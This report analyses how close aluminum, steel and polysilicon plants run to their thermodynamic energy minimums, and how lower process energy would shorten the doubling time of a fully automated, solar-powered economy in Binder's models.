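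Making wafers thinner saves less silicon than the change in thickness suggests, because each cut still wastes about the same amount. A 110-micrometer wafer is 27 percent thinner than a 150-micrometer one but requires only 21 percent less silicon. Manufacturers also have less reason to make wafers thinner when polysilicon is cheap. In 2024, as its price fell, the average thickness of the most common type of wafer rose from 125 to 130 micrometers.

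## Why plants stay above the minimum

A plant can reach the Gibbs minimum only by running infinitely slowly. When a cell or furnace supplies exactly the minimum work, metal forms and turns back into oxide at the same rate, so there is no net output. To produce any metal, the plant has to supply more work, and the extra energy ends up as heat.

### The energy cost of speed

When the extra push is small, the production rate rises in proportion to it. The energy wasted on each kilogram is then

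$$e_{\text{waste}} = a\,r$$

where r is the production rate per unit of equipment and a is a constant that depends on the design. Running twice as fast wastes twice as much energy per kilogram. Spreading the same output over twice as much equipment halves the waste.

Electrical resistance is the simplest reason plants use more than the minimum energy. The voltage needed to push current through a molten salt rises in proportion to the current, while the charge needed to make a kilogram of metal stays the same. Each kilogram therefore takes more energy at a higher current.

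Heat exchangers work in a similar way. Heat crosses a steel wall faster when the temperature difference is larger, but it loses more exergy. If steam at 250 °C heats liquor at 200 °C in an alumina refinery, the share of the heat that is exergy falls from 43 to 37 percent. With steam at 225 °C, it would fall only from 40 to 37 percent, but the heat exchanger would need twice the surface area.

Reactions also slow down as they use up their ingredients. If the rate is proportional to the amount of gas left, a reactor that converts half its gas has to be twice as long to convert three-quarters, and almost seven times as long to convert 99 percent. Plants often let some gas leave unreacted instead, then use energy to separate it and heat it for another pass. But a longer reactor doesn't always help. In a blast furnace, the gas stops reacting because it has reached equilibrium with the hot iron,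 so a taller shaft wouldn't convert more of it.

### Halving the current in an aluminum cell

The 4.1-volt aluminum cell described earlier shows how much energy a slower process could save. Its anodes carry about 0.8 amperes per square centimeter. Halving that current would halve the voltage due to resistance. The extra voltage at the electrode surfaces would fall much less, probably by about 0.1 volts, because it depends mostly on the logarithm of the current.

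| Part of the voltage | Volts at 0.8 A/cm² | Volts at 0.4 A/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Extra voltage at the electrode surfaces | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Resistance of the bath | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Resistance of the carbon anodes and cathode | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Conductors between cells | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.1 | 2.85 |

If current efficiency stayed at 94 percent, saving 1.25 volts would cut electricity use from 13.0 to 9.0 kWh/kg. But current efficiency would probably fall, because aluminum dissolves in the bath and turns back into alumina at roughly the same rate whatever the current. Halving the current would therefore double the wasted share of the current from 6 to 12 percent. At 88 percent current efficiency, the cell would use 9.7 kWh/kg, a saving of 3.3 rather than 4.0.

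The smelter would need about 2.1 times as many cells for the same output, since each one carries half the current and uses it slightly less efficiently. For each 450-kiloampere cell that makes 3.4 tonnes a day, the change saves about 11,400 kWh a day and requires 1.1 extra cells. Suppose an extra cell contains 50 tonnes of aluminum conductors, which take 80 MJ/kg to make, and 150 tonnes of steel, carbon and brick, which take an average of 25 MJ/kg. The change would then take about 215 days to save as much energy as was used to make the extra materials. These masses are guesses, but recovering the energy in several months would be excellent for a smelter that runs for decades and poor for an industry trying to double every few months.

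A company that pays for both electricity and equipment has a best current density somewhere in between. Let p be the price of energy and c the cost of owning a unit of equipment for a given time. The part of the cost per kilogram that depends on speed is

$$p\,a\,r + \frac{c}{r}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{c}{p\,a}}$$

The more expensive cells are relative to energy, the higher the best current density. If energy became four times as expensive relative to cells, the best current density would halve. Lord Kelvin worked out the same rule for the thickness of power cables in 1881.

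Apart from cost, the smelter has to keep each cell's bath molten, which it does with the cell's waste heat. The process itself takes about 6.3 kWh/kg, so the half-current cell would have at most 3.4 kWh/kg left over as heat, half as much as before. It would also make less than half as much metal per hour, so its heat supply would be less than a quarter of the original, and the bath would freeze in an ordinary steel box.

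Dupuis modeled how a cell could run on so little heat. In a series of computer designs with the same steel shell, the current falls by 30 percent, from 762.5 to 530 kiloamperes, and electricity use falls from 12.85 to 10.0 kWh/kg. Heat loss has to drop from 1,328 to 478 kilowatts. The lower current alone would roughly halve the heat from resistance, and better conductors and a gap of only 2.5 centimeters between the electrodes account for much of the rest of the reduction.

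Keeping the heat in requires several design changes. The lining under the cathode is 55 centimeters thick, and one version of the design buries the anodes under 25 centimeters of cover. The copper bars that carry current out of the cell have a narrow section that heats up, which keeps heat from flowing out along the metal. Raised edges on the cathode hold back half the depth of the aluminum pool, so less hot metal faces the sidewall.

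The bath would run only 5.8 °C above its freezing point, close to the level at which the Auckland simulation predicted sludge. Dupuis also warns that the extra insulation low on the sidewalls makes a leak more likely if the bath stays too hot for long. Dupuis says the design reaches 10 kWh/kg "at least on paper." A smelter using it would need 1.4 times as many cells.

### Why silicon deposition benefits from speed

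Polysilicon plants have the opposite problem. A rod at 1,100 °C loses heat every hour, whether silicon builds up on it quickly or slowly, so faster growth spreads the loss over more silicon. Adding a term for this to the earlier formula gives

$$e = e_0 + a\,r + \frac{b}{r}$$

where e₀ is the energy the process would need without losses and b is the heat that a unit of equipment loses per hour. Energy use is lowest at r = √(b/a). Below that rate, speeding up saves energy, and above it, slowing down does.

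Deposition in the average Chinese plant uses 41.5 kWh/kg, and all but 2.5 kWh/kg of that leaves as heat. If rods grew twice as fast and lost heat at the same rate, deposition would use about 22 kWh/kg. The real saving would be smaller, because part of the heat leaves in the exhaust gas, and faster growth takes more gas. Faster growth can also make the rods rough and uneven.

An aluminum cell has less freedom than a deposition reactor, because engineers have to lower its resistance and its heat loss together.

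Larger equipment loses less heat per kilogram of product. Doubling every dimension of a furnace increases its surface area fourfold and its volume eightfold, so if output per cubic meter stays the same, heat loss per kilogram halves. Dupuis's cell is unusually wide for a similar reason.

### The U.S. bandwidth studies

It is harder to calculate how much of the gap engineers could close in practice. The most detailed attempts are two studies for the U.S. government: Jamison and colleagues (2015) on steel, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Savings Opportunities* (2017) on aluminum. Both use 2010 production and compare four levels of energy use. One of these, the practical minimum, is the energy plants would use if technologies then under development worked and companies adopted them.

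| Level | Steel industry, trillion Btu a year | Blast furnace, GJ per tonne of hot metal | Aluminum products studied, trillion Btu a year | Smelting cells, kWh per kg of aluminum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical in 2010 | 999 | 13.6 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| Best existing technology | 759 | 12.9 | 36.6 | 11.7 |
| Practical minimum | 609 | 11.0 | 25.3 | 7.9 |
| Thermodynamic minimum | 381 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 6.0 |

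Both studies count delivered energy inside the plant gates and leave out feedstock energy, so the aluminum figures exclude the carbon in the anodes. The steel study also leaves out pelletizing, which happens at the mine. The aluminum totals cover only the metal for vehicles, aircraft, wind turbines and gas tanks, about 28 percent of U.S. production. They include recycling and rolling. Neither study covers cost.

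The practical minimum for steel is 39 percent below typical use, a saving of 390 trillion Btu. Existing technology would provide 240 trillion of that, but 130 trillion would come from rolling mills and only 8 trillion from ironmaking. The ironmaking figure is probably too low, because Jamison and colleagues appear to have subtracted 10 trillion Btu of natural gas feedstock from current energy use but not from the improved level. Their per-tonne figures give a saving of about 17 trillion. Even so, existing technology would save little in ironmaking, the step that matters most to an industry building from ore. Saving up to 49 trillion Btu more there would require technology that was still unproven.

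The steel estimates could overstate or understate the potential savings. U.S. mills ran well below capacity in 2010, which raised their energy use per tonne and made the potential savings look larger. For technologies under development, Jamison and colleagues started from the developers' own claims. But they used only the most efficient option for each process instead of combining several, and they ignored basic research.

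Aluminum's apparently larger potential for savings, with a practical minimum 49 percent below typical use, depends on two figures that aren't credible. For smelting, the U.S. Department of Energy credits a single technology, the wettable cathode, with saving 7.2 kWh/kg from typical use, but the entire bath in a 4.1-volt cell uses only 4.8 kWh/kg. Even if the bath had no resistance, such a cell would use 8.2 kWh/kg, more than the supposed practical minimum of 7.9.

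The other problem is in alumina refining, where the practical minimum of 5.4 MJ per kilogram of aluminum exactly equals the fuel an efficient kiln needs to dry the alumina. That figure seems to leave out the steam for dissolving the ore and evaporating water, which usually takes more energy than the kiln.

The same study lists a cell with several pairs of electrodes that would use 11.1 kWh/kg. If smelting used that cell and refining used the best existing technology, the potential saving would be 31 percent instead of 49 percent. The study also lists carbothermic reduction at 8.5 kWh/kg, but that figure leaves out the carbon. Its figure of 11.7 kWh/kg for the best existing smelters may also be optimistic, since the efficient commercial smelters described earlier used 12.6 to 12.8 kWh/kg.

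Both studies call the gap between the practical and thermodynamic minimums "impractical," but they define the word differently. In 2015 it meant that more research might bring no further savings. By 2017 the Department accepted that technologies then being modeled might eventually close some of the gap. The practical minimum therefore summarizes what laboratories were working on at the time, and a later study could put it lower.

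Neither study seems to have a newer edition. The closest recent equivalent is the 2025 comparison by Kerekeš and colleagues, which measures the gap but doesn't estimate how much of it new technology could close.

### Could energy use per tonne fall by half?

Gutowski and colleagues asked in 2013 whether the world could halve the energy it uses to make steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminum while doubling production by 2050. That would require cutting energy per tonne by 75 percent. They considered four strategies regardless of cost, including using the best available technology everywhere, adopting newer processes and recycling much more.

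Even the most aggressive combination cut energy per tonne by only about 50 percent, according to MIT News. If production doubled, total energy use would stay about the same. Gutowski, who leads a research group on manufacturing and the environment at MIT, concluded that the target "appears to be beyond what industry can do by itself."

The 50 percent figure probably overstates what better processes could do for an automated industry growing from ore, because part of it comes from recycling, which would contribute little in such an industry. The study covers processes that researchers could describe in 2013, so it doesn't set a limit on all future technology. It also leaves out silicon.

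### Do past gains predict future ones?

The history of smelting suggests that mature processes have few energy savings left to make. Smelters have always had a strong reason to save electricity, yet their average use was falling by only 0.4 percent a year before 2009. At that pace, cutting use from 13.0 kWh/kg to the 10.0 in Dupuis's design would take 66 years. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* points out that increasingly exact studies of the cell's energy needs left the basic problem of heat loss unchanged.

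Audits of working plants also found few easy savings. According to Jamison and colleagues, government engineers assessed 53 U.S. steel and related plants between 2006 and 2011, most of them with electric furnaces. The potential savings they identified averaged 6.2 percent.

But progress could also have been slow because saving energy wasn't worth the cost. Energy was cheap, engineers and maintenance crews were expensive, and companies had little reason to scrap plants that could run for decades. Iron and steel companies typically spent less than 1 percent of their sales on research, according to 2007 figures cited by Jamison and colleagues. Improving an existing plant also often means shutting part of it down.

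Oxygen converters are a good example of energy savings that companies left unused. The average U.S. converter used 0.67 GJ per tonne of steel, including later refining. The best converters used a net −0.35 GJ per tonne, supplying more energy than they consumed, because their plants captured the gas and steam. But according to a 2000 study, capturing the gas didn't pay in the United States.

Energy use can fall quickly in an industry that keeps building new plants. Electricity use per kilogram of polysilicon in China fell by 4.3 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, about ten times as fast as in aluminum smelting. New construction may not explain all of the difference, because polysilicon plants were also much further above their minimum. An aluminum smelter couldn't keep up that rate for long, since eight years of it would take a cell from 13.0 kWh/kg to 9.1.

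Automation would remove some of these obstacles but not others. Most clearly, plants would be newer. If capacity doubles every year, at least half of all plants are less than a year old, so the average plant soon uses nearly the best design available. According to the bandwidth studies' estimates, that alone could save about a quarter of the energy used in steel and aluminum production, though much of the saving in steel is in rolling.

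More engineering labor would also help. Dupuis describes working on the low-energy cell "only very sporadically" over several years, and nobody has built a prototype. An automated industry could assign thousands of AI engineers to designing and testing many such cells at once. It could also monitor every cell closely enough to run it safely with the bath only a few degrees above its freezing point.

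Testing would still take time, because cell linings and inert anodes can fail after years of corrosion, and cheap labor can't shorten a two-year test to a month. However, a fast-growing industry could accept equipment that wears out sooner. If cells lasted two years and output doubled every year, a quarter of new cells would replace old ones, compared with 94 percent in an industry growing 3 percent a year. Designs that smelters reject today because their walls or electrodes fail too soon might therefore be good enough.

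Automation would not necessarily favor slower, more efficient cells. The best current density depends on the price of energy relative to equipment, and robots would make both solar panels and smelting cells cheaper. Rapid growth also favors running each cell at a higher current, because metal used to build extra cells is not available for other equipment.

Past trends are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an automated industry could adopt the best existing designs. They are better evidence of how hard it is to improve on those designs, at least in aluminum smelting, where companies had strong reasons to save electricity but were still limited by the cell's heat balance. Using much less energy than today's best smelters would require a cell that keeps its contents molten with much less heat, and more engineers would help only if such a cell can be made to last.

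## How much lower process energy would shorten doubling times

If production methods otherwise stayed as they are today, even eliminating all energy inputs would speed up growth only modestly. In Binder's input-output model, a fully automated U.S. economy that reinvests everything it makes can grow at a continuous rate of at most 1.15 per year, doubling every 7.2 months. Setting every energy input to zero raises the rate to about 1.5 per year and cuts the doubling time to 5.5 months. Interpolation between those two results gives a doubling time of about 6.4 months if every industry halved its energy use. Ideal smelters and furnaces would shorten the doubling time by less than that unless they could halve the whole economy's energy use.

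The 7.2-month doubling time is shorter than the figure of about a year in Binder's published summary because this version of the model assumes factories run at emergency production levels, leaves out offices and other capital that exist only for human workers, and ignores construction delays. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gets a growth rate of 0.88 per year with sector-by-sector delays included, which gives a doubling time of 9.5 months.

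Energy matters much more if the economy stops using fossil fuels. The model economy grows by at most 0.48 a year when it runs on today's utility-scale solar plants, and doubles in 17 months. A solar plant has to run for 1.57 years to supply the electricity used in building another one. By the same measure, machine-tool makers replace their own inputs in 29 days and steel mills in 19 days. Electricity generation is therefore the bottleneck, and the 1.57 years alone rule out doubling in less than 13 months.

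### The materials in a present solar plant

Lowering process energy can shorten that payback only by the share that comes from making materials. Silicon's share is the easiest to estimate. A common 182-millimeter wafer contains 10 grams of silicon and produces about 7.9 watts in full sun if the cell is 24 percent efficient. A kilowatt of panels therefore has 1.27 kg of silicon in its wafers, which takes 1.94 kg of polysilicon to make. Turning the wafers into cells also takes 16.6 to 19.9 kWh of electricity per square meter (Stucki 2026, *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*), or about 76 kWh per kilowatt.

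The amount of metal depends on the mounting. IEA PVPS's *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) has separate inventories for fixed frames and for frames that follow the sun. For each kilowatt, the table assumes round figures of 60 kg of steel, 10 kg of aluminum, and 400 kWh for everything else, including glass, plastics, copper, concrete, inverters and transport. The middle column uses molten oxide electrolysis for iron, the inert-anode cell with a 2-centimeter gap for aluminum, and granular polysilicon.

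| Energy per kW of panels (kWh) | Today | Better processes | Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 60 kg | 350 | 277 | 111 |
| Aluminum, 10 kg | 256 | 163 | 81 |
| Polysilicon, 1.94 kg | 166 | 112 | 16 |
| Crystal growth and sawing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Making cells | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Everything else (assumed) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,080 | 735 |
| Payback at 1,800 kWh a year, months | 8.7 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
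| Shortest doubling time, months | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Lowering the process energy of all three materials to the Gibbs floor would shorten the payback time by 43 percent. That figure stays between 39 and 46 percent for 30 to 90 kg of steel, but falls to 33 percent if the "everything else" row is doubled. The better processes would shorten the payback time by 17 percent, though nobody has yet run most of them at full scale. Most of the saving in polysilicon comes from purification. Ideal reduction of quartz to silicon would save only about 30 kWh of the 150.

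*An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) gives payback times of 0.5 to 1.2 years for U.S. plants, with a benchmark of 0.6, so the 8.7 months is within its range. Such studies usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned, which shortens the payback wherever the solar plant's makers used fuel instead of electricity. Binder's 1.57 years is more than twice both the 8.7 months and that benchmark, probably because dollar tables also include the electricity used to provide services and equipment that a list of materials leaves out.

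### A solar system built to last one year

Binder also calculated how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to make it if engineers designed it for fast reproduction. In this design, each part lasts one year instead of 25. The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter and contains two half-micrometer layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Binder assumes that it converts 25 percent of sunlight into electricity. At a sunny site, it would average 40 watts per square meter over day and night, after losses from dust and heat.

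In the version examined here, a transmission line carries the power 1,000 km, and batteries supply it at night. The line uses 2.9 kg of aluminum and 13 kg of tower steel for each kilowatt it carries. The batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. They return only about 55 percent of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, but their main ingredient is iron ore and they need about a tenth as much material.

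| Part of the system | Payback at current material energies, days | Payback at the Gibbs floor, days |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Wiring, converters and transmission line | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The floor column applies to every material in the system, including plastics and copper. Silicon hardly matters here because the panels contain none. The only silicon is in the power converters' switches, about 4 grams per square meter of panel. Polysilicon plants use far more energy than the minimum work of separation, which matters a lot for present panels but has almost no effect on this design.

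Aluminum matters most. Smelting it accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days, nearly all for the transmission line.

### Counting the factories

Under the simple payback bound, this system could double every 7.2 days at the fastest. That figure leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, rolling mills and panel factories, which an economy growing this fast can't spread over decades of production.

Suppose the system's output is P and grows by a fraction g each day. It has to add gP of new capacity daily, which takes energy gPT, where T is the payback time of 10.4 days. Now take one step in the supply chain, such as smelting. If that step accounts for t days of the payback time, its plants use energy at a rate of gPt. Let b be the plants' breakeven time, meaning the number of days they must run before the energy passing through them equals the energy spent building them. The plants then embody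 energy equal to bgPt. They also have to grow by a fraction g each day, so building more of them takes g²Pbt. Adding up all the steps and setting the total equal to the system's output gives

$$gT + g^2B = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g\,(T + gB) = 1, \qquad \text{with} \qquad B = \sum_i t_i\,b_i$$

Because B multiplies days by days, its unit is days squared. Binder estimates it from 36 processes:

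| Process | Direct energy t, days | Breakeven time b, days | Contribution to B, days² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46.1 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 28.9 |
| Making silicon switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17.3 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 7.9 |
| Making battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 |
| All other steps | 6.5 | – | 46 |
| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

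Solving the quadratic gives

$$g = \frac{-T + \sqrt{T^2 + 4B}}{2B} = \frac{-10.4 + \sqrt{108 + 616}}{308} = 0.0536 \text{ per day}$$

or a doubling time of 12.9 days. At that rate, 56 percent of the system's output goes into new panels, lines and batteries, and 44 percent into the factories that make them. Silicon switches account for 1 percent of the direct energy but 11 percent of B, because chip factories embody so much energy relative to what flows through them.

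The same formula gives a rough answer for an economy running on present solar plants. With T at 1.57 years, matching Binder's growth rate of 0.48 per year requires a B of about 1.08 years squared. If better processes cut T by 17 percent, as in the solar plant table, the doubling time falls from 17.3 months to 15.6. If the materials are made at the Gibbs floor, it falls to 13.1 months. These estimates hold B fixed and assume that materials make up the same share of the payback in Binder's model as in that table.

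### Three cases with less process energy

The following cases are new arithmetic with Binder's formula, not results that Binder published.

If the energy used in aluminum smelting fell from the 76 MJ/kg in Binder's design to the minimum of 29, smelting would account for 1.1 days of the payback instead of 2.97, and T would drop to 8.6 days. The cells would still be needed, so B would stay at 154. The doubling time would fall from 12.9 days to 12.1. With the best cell design described earlier and an efficient refinery, energy use would be about 59 MJ/kg and the doubling time would fall only to 12.6 days.

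Making every material in the power system with the minimum possible energy lowers the payback time, T, to 3.4 days. If the factories still take as much energy to build as before, the doubling time is 9.9 days. Doubling time falls by less than a quarter even though T falls by two-thirds, because 76 percent of the output now goes into building factories.

Factories are also made of steel, aluminum and other materials, so with ideal processes they would take less energy to build. If B falls in proportion to T, to about 50 days squared, the doubling time falls from 12.9 days to 6.2, which is less than the two-thirds fall in the payback. This is because faster growth requires more factories for each unit of existing capacity, and each has had less time to repay the energy that went into it. For the doubling time to fall by two-thirds, B would have to fall by eight-ninths.

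For small improvements to Binder's design, the formula gives a 0.39 percent shorter doubling time for each 1 percent cut in T, and a 0.31 percent shorter one for each 1 percent cut in B. A process that saves energy but needs much more equipment can therefore slow growth.

### When an efficient smelter slows growth

Binder's estimate for a smelting cell shows how this can happen. The cell is a lighter version of an ordinary Hall-Héroult cell, designed to last a year.

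| Part of the cell | Mass, tonnes | Embodied energy, GJ |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon anode and cathode blocks | 44.9 | 1,570 |
| Steel shell, bars and hoods | 27.0 | 360 |
| Aluminum conductors | 4.3 | 327 |
| Molten bath | 14.0 | 210 |
| Firebrick | 24.7 | 74 |
| Concrete pad | 86.4 | 71 |
| Other rectifier parts | 0.5 | 22 |
| Total | 202 | 2,630 |

The cell makes about 810 tonnes of aluminum a year, or 2.2 tonnes a day. At 76 MJ/kg, that comes to about 62,000 GJ a year, so the cell breaks even in 16 days.

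Running cells at half the current saves 3.3 kWh/kg, as calculated earlier, but requires 1.1 extra cells for each existing one. Here, the change saves 26 GJ a day and the extra equipment takes 2,900 GJ to make, so it takes 110 days to save that much energy. In Binder's system, the change would cut T by 0.5 days but add 51 days² to B, raising the doubling time from 12.9 days to 13.9.

An energy-saving investment speeds up growth only if it saves as much energy as it took to make within 1/g days. That limit is 19 days when the system doubles in 12.9 days, and about 530 days when it doubles once a year. Half-current cells would therefore speed up an industry that doubles yearly but slow one that doubles every two weeks. They start to help when the doubling time exceeds 76 days with Binder's light cell, or about 150 days with the heavier one assumed earlier.

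Neither floor case is a realistic target, because plants that run closer to the minimum energy use need more equipment, and B would probably rise as T fell.

### Delays in building and transport

The calculations above leave out the delay between spending energy to make a panel or factory and putting it to work. In a system growing by 5.4 percent a day, a ten-day delay has the same effect on growth as multiplying the energy requirement by 1.7, because the energy could have gone into panels that were already powering the production of more panels. In general, a delay of L days multiplies the effective energy requirement by e^(gL), where g is the daily growth rate.

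Binder estimates an average delay of 2.4 days for the solar-powered system, excluding transport. Most steps take hours. Refining copper or nickel takes about a week but uses little of the energy, and a new panel field has to wait for sunrise. Most factories need two to three weeks, and aluminum cells and porcelain kilns need up to five, partly because their linings crack if they warm up too fast. These delays raise Binder's doubling time from 13 days to 16.

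A simplified calculation extends this to the three cases. It assumes that the energy for a factory is spent evenly over D days before the factory opens:

$$g\left[\,T e^{gL} + B\,\frac{e^{gD} - 1}{D}\,\right] = 1$$

Setting L to 2.4 days and D to 22 reproduces Binder's 16 days.

| Case | T, days | B, days² | Doubling time before delays, days | With delays, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's design | 10.4 | 154 | 12.9 | 15.9 |
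| Ideal aluminum smelting | 8.6 | 154 | 12.1 | 15.1 |
| All materials at the floor, factories unchanged | 3.4 | 154 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| All materials at the floor, factories cheaper in proportion | 3.4 | 50 | 6.2 | 9.3 |

Delays add about three days to the doubling time in each case, so the saving from better processes is a smaller part of the total. In the most favorable case, doubling is 41 percent faster with delays and 52 percent faster without them.

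*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains, using a one-sector example, that once the delay is comparable to the doubling time, growth depends mainly on the delay and only logarithmically on how productive the equipment is. With no delay, halving a 20-day payback time cuts the doubling time from 14 days to 7. If everything takes an extra 20 days to arrive, the same improvement cuts the doubling time from 24 days to 16.

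Moving goods between sites adds to the delay at every link in the supply chain, and materials pass through two or three links before they become a finished solar field. Binder finds that the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across four versions of the system, even with twelve days lost at each link.

### How reliable are the inputs?

Binder's general comparison of 123 materials uses primary energy, which exaggerates how far an electric economy could cut its energy use. For the solar design, the effect depends on the material. The figure for aluminum, 76 MJ/kg, needs no correction because it is almost the same as the delivered total for good practice given earlier, 77 MJ/kg. Whether the figures for plastics, copper and nickel need correcting is less clear. If everything except the aluminum and the steel in the towers had been counted at twice its delivered energy,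 the true payback would be about 7.7 days, and ideal processes would shorten it by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.1.

Binder's figure for steel, by contrast, is too low. It is 13 MJ/kg, less than any present or proposed route from ore described earlier would use. Using 19.5 MJ/kg, roughly the energy for hydrogen reduction plus rolling, for the tower steel alone would add a day to the payback time.

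The minimum energy for plastics also depends on where the carbon comes from. Binder puts the minimum for polyethylene at 17.5 MJ/kg and lists coal, oil and gas as the main sources of carbon. Making polyethylene from carbon dioxide and water would take at least 45 MJ/kg, since burning it releases about that much. Using the 45 MJ/kg figure for all the plastic in the panels would raise the payback time at the floor from 3.4 days to about 4.2.

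For the silicon switches, Binder gives a floor of 8.0 MJ/kg, but making silicon from quartz takes at least 30.5 MJ/kg. The difference could come from counting a packaged device that is about a quarter silicon by weight, or from a mix-up of units, since 30.5 MJ is 8.47 kWh. Either way, the error in the floor changes the payback time by at most 0.04 days. The figure of 66 MJ/kg for making the switches today is a bigger concern, because even solar wafers take 616 MJ/kg. Using the wafer figure for the silicon would add about 0.15 days if the device were a quarter silicon and a full day if it were all silicon. Chips would add more, because they need purer silicon and many more processing steps.

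B is much less certain than T. Binder developed the power system with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to list the materials for the lightest plant that could perform each step for a year and to estimate how long each plant would take to build. Nobody has built such plants, and some of the lists look optimistic. For example, the smelting cell carries nearly 300 kiloamperes with only 4.3 tonnes of aluminum conductors. Thin conductors waste voltage, which would raise the cell's electricity use. Giving the cell 32 tonnes, in proportion to the 50 tonnes assumed earlier for a larger cell, would lengthen its breakeven time from 16 days to 28 and the system's doubling time from 12.9 days to 13.8.

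Binder checked the breakeven times against the 2017 input-output tables. For aluminum, the tables imply a breakeven time of 38 days instead of 16. Among the ten largest contributors to B, most of the plants in the design are between one and six times lighter than their counterparts in the tables. Trucks are 19 times lighter, mainly because the design runs them around the clock. Two of the designed plants are heavier.

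In a separate calculation, Binder priced the whole system with today's factories and their suppliers, which lengthened the doubling time from 13 days to 32. With T still at 10.4 days, B is then about 1,700 days squared, eleven times the original. At that value, the benefit of efficient processes depends mainly on how they change the cost of building factories. Cutting the process energy of all the materials to the minimum would shorten doubling from 32 days to 30 if factories stayed as costly to build, or to about 18 if they became cheaper in proportion.

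Several parts of the design are also unproven. Binder notes that the catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but must last a year. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale.

### Using less material

Binder's design has a short energy payback time because it uses less material. The plastic film takes about 41 MJ/kg to make, twice as much as rolled steel, but it weighs only 100 grams per square meter. The two 2-millimeter sheets of glass in many present panels weigh 10 kg per square meter. With its local wiring and converters, and without batteries or a long power line, the film generates the energy used to make the system in 1.7 days, about 150 times faster than the present plant in the earlier table. Ideal processes couldn't bring a similar speedup, since the metals now take only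 two to three times their minimum energy.

Shortening the transmission line helps in the same way. If the factories stand beside the panels and still use batteries, T falls from 10.4 days to 4.3 and B from 154 to 66. Doubling then takes 7.3 days before delays, compared with 9.9 days with a 1,000 km line, unchanged factories and every material made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy. Putting the factories beside the panels would not require better smelters, but ore and other materials would have to travel farther.

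Accepting a shorter life makes such thin equipment possible, and fast growth keeps replacements to a small share of production. If output doubles every two weeks, replacing panels that last 60 days would add only about 5 percent to production. If output doubles once a year, half of all new one-year panels would replace old ones. Thin panels would still be worthwhile then, because the material saved would outweigh the doubling of the energy spent on them.

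For the economy as a whole, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 a year to a little under 0.85. This percentage gain is almost as large as the gain from making energy free, and about half of it comes from buildings. Binder argues that today's equipment is durable because interest rates are low. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment at 5 percent interest, but in an economy that doubles yearly, total output would grow a billionfold during its life. The estimate relies on Claude's judgment, not measurements, of how far engineers could lighten each type of equipment, and Binder considers this way of speeding growth less certain than removing offices.

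Solar manufacturers are already saving material, though more gradually. Stucki told pv magazine (*IEA-PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*, 2026) that factories growing silicon crystals now use a clearly larger share of silicon recycled on site. Each kilogram recovered replaces one that would have needed both the arc furnace and purification.

Forethought expects the cost of robots and other machines to halve after every one to five doublings of their number, as it has for many manufactured goods. Energy per kilogram of metal can't keep falling this way for long, because it can halve only once or twice before reaching the minimum. Any further improvement would have to come from lighter products, lighter factories or shorter delays.

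### Replies and other bottlenecks

An engineer who replied to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* suggested making the machines smaller. Many industrial processes run about N times faster when everything is N times smaller, and the engineer estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for machines one-fifth the size. Most of the small machines would make copies of themselves, while a few would make full-sized goods. The engineer listed ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions to the scaling rule. Ovens are an important exception because shrinking a smelter would raise its process energy, even if the smelter were faster to build.

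Other readers questioned whether energy would be the limit. One argued that advanced computer chips could be the main bottleneck, since their factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment a self-reproducing economy needs and that extra investment could compensate for long lead times, but Binder had not examined the question in detail. In later work on energy, Binder also says that vehicles, robots and chips might constrain growth more than power does.

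The present input-output figures support that caution. If machine-tool makers still needed 29 days to replace their own inputs, that alone would keep industry from doubling in less than 20 days. Improving smelters so that the energy system could double in 10 days instead of 13 would therefore not make industry double any faster. If energy were free but the rest of industry kept its 2017 methods, the doubling time would still be 5.5 months.

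A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected more broadly that the analyses show such rapid growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood."

All these doubling times apply to an economy that has already shifted toward making machines and power plants, a shift that would take years. Binder estimates that after full automation began, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Consumption would slow growth further. Binder calculates that an economy that could otherwise double every year would double every 20 months if people consumed half of its output.
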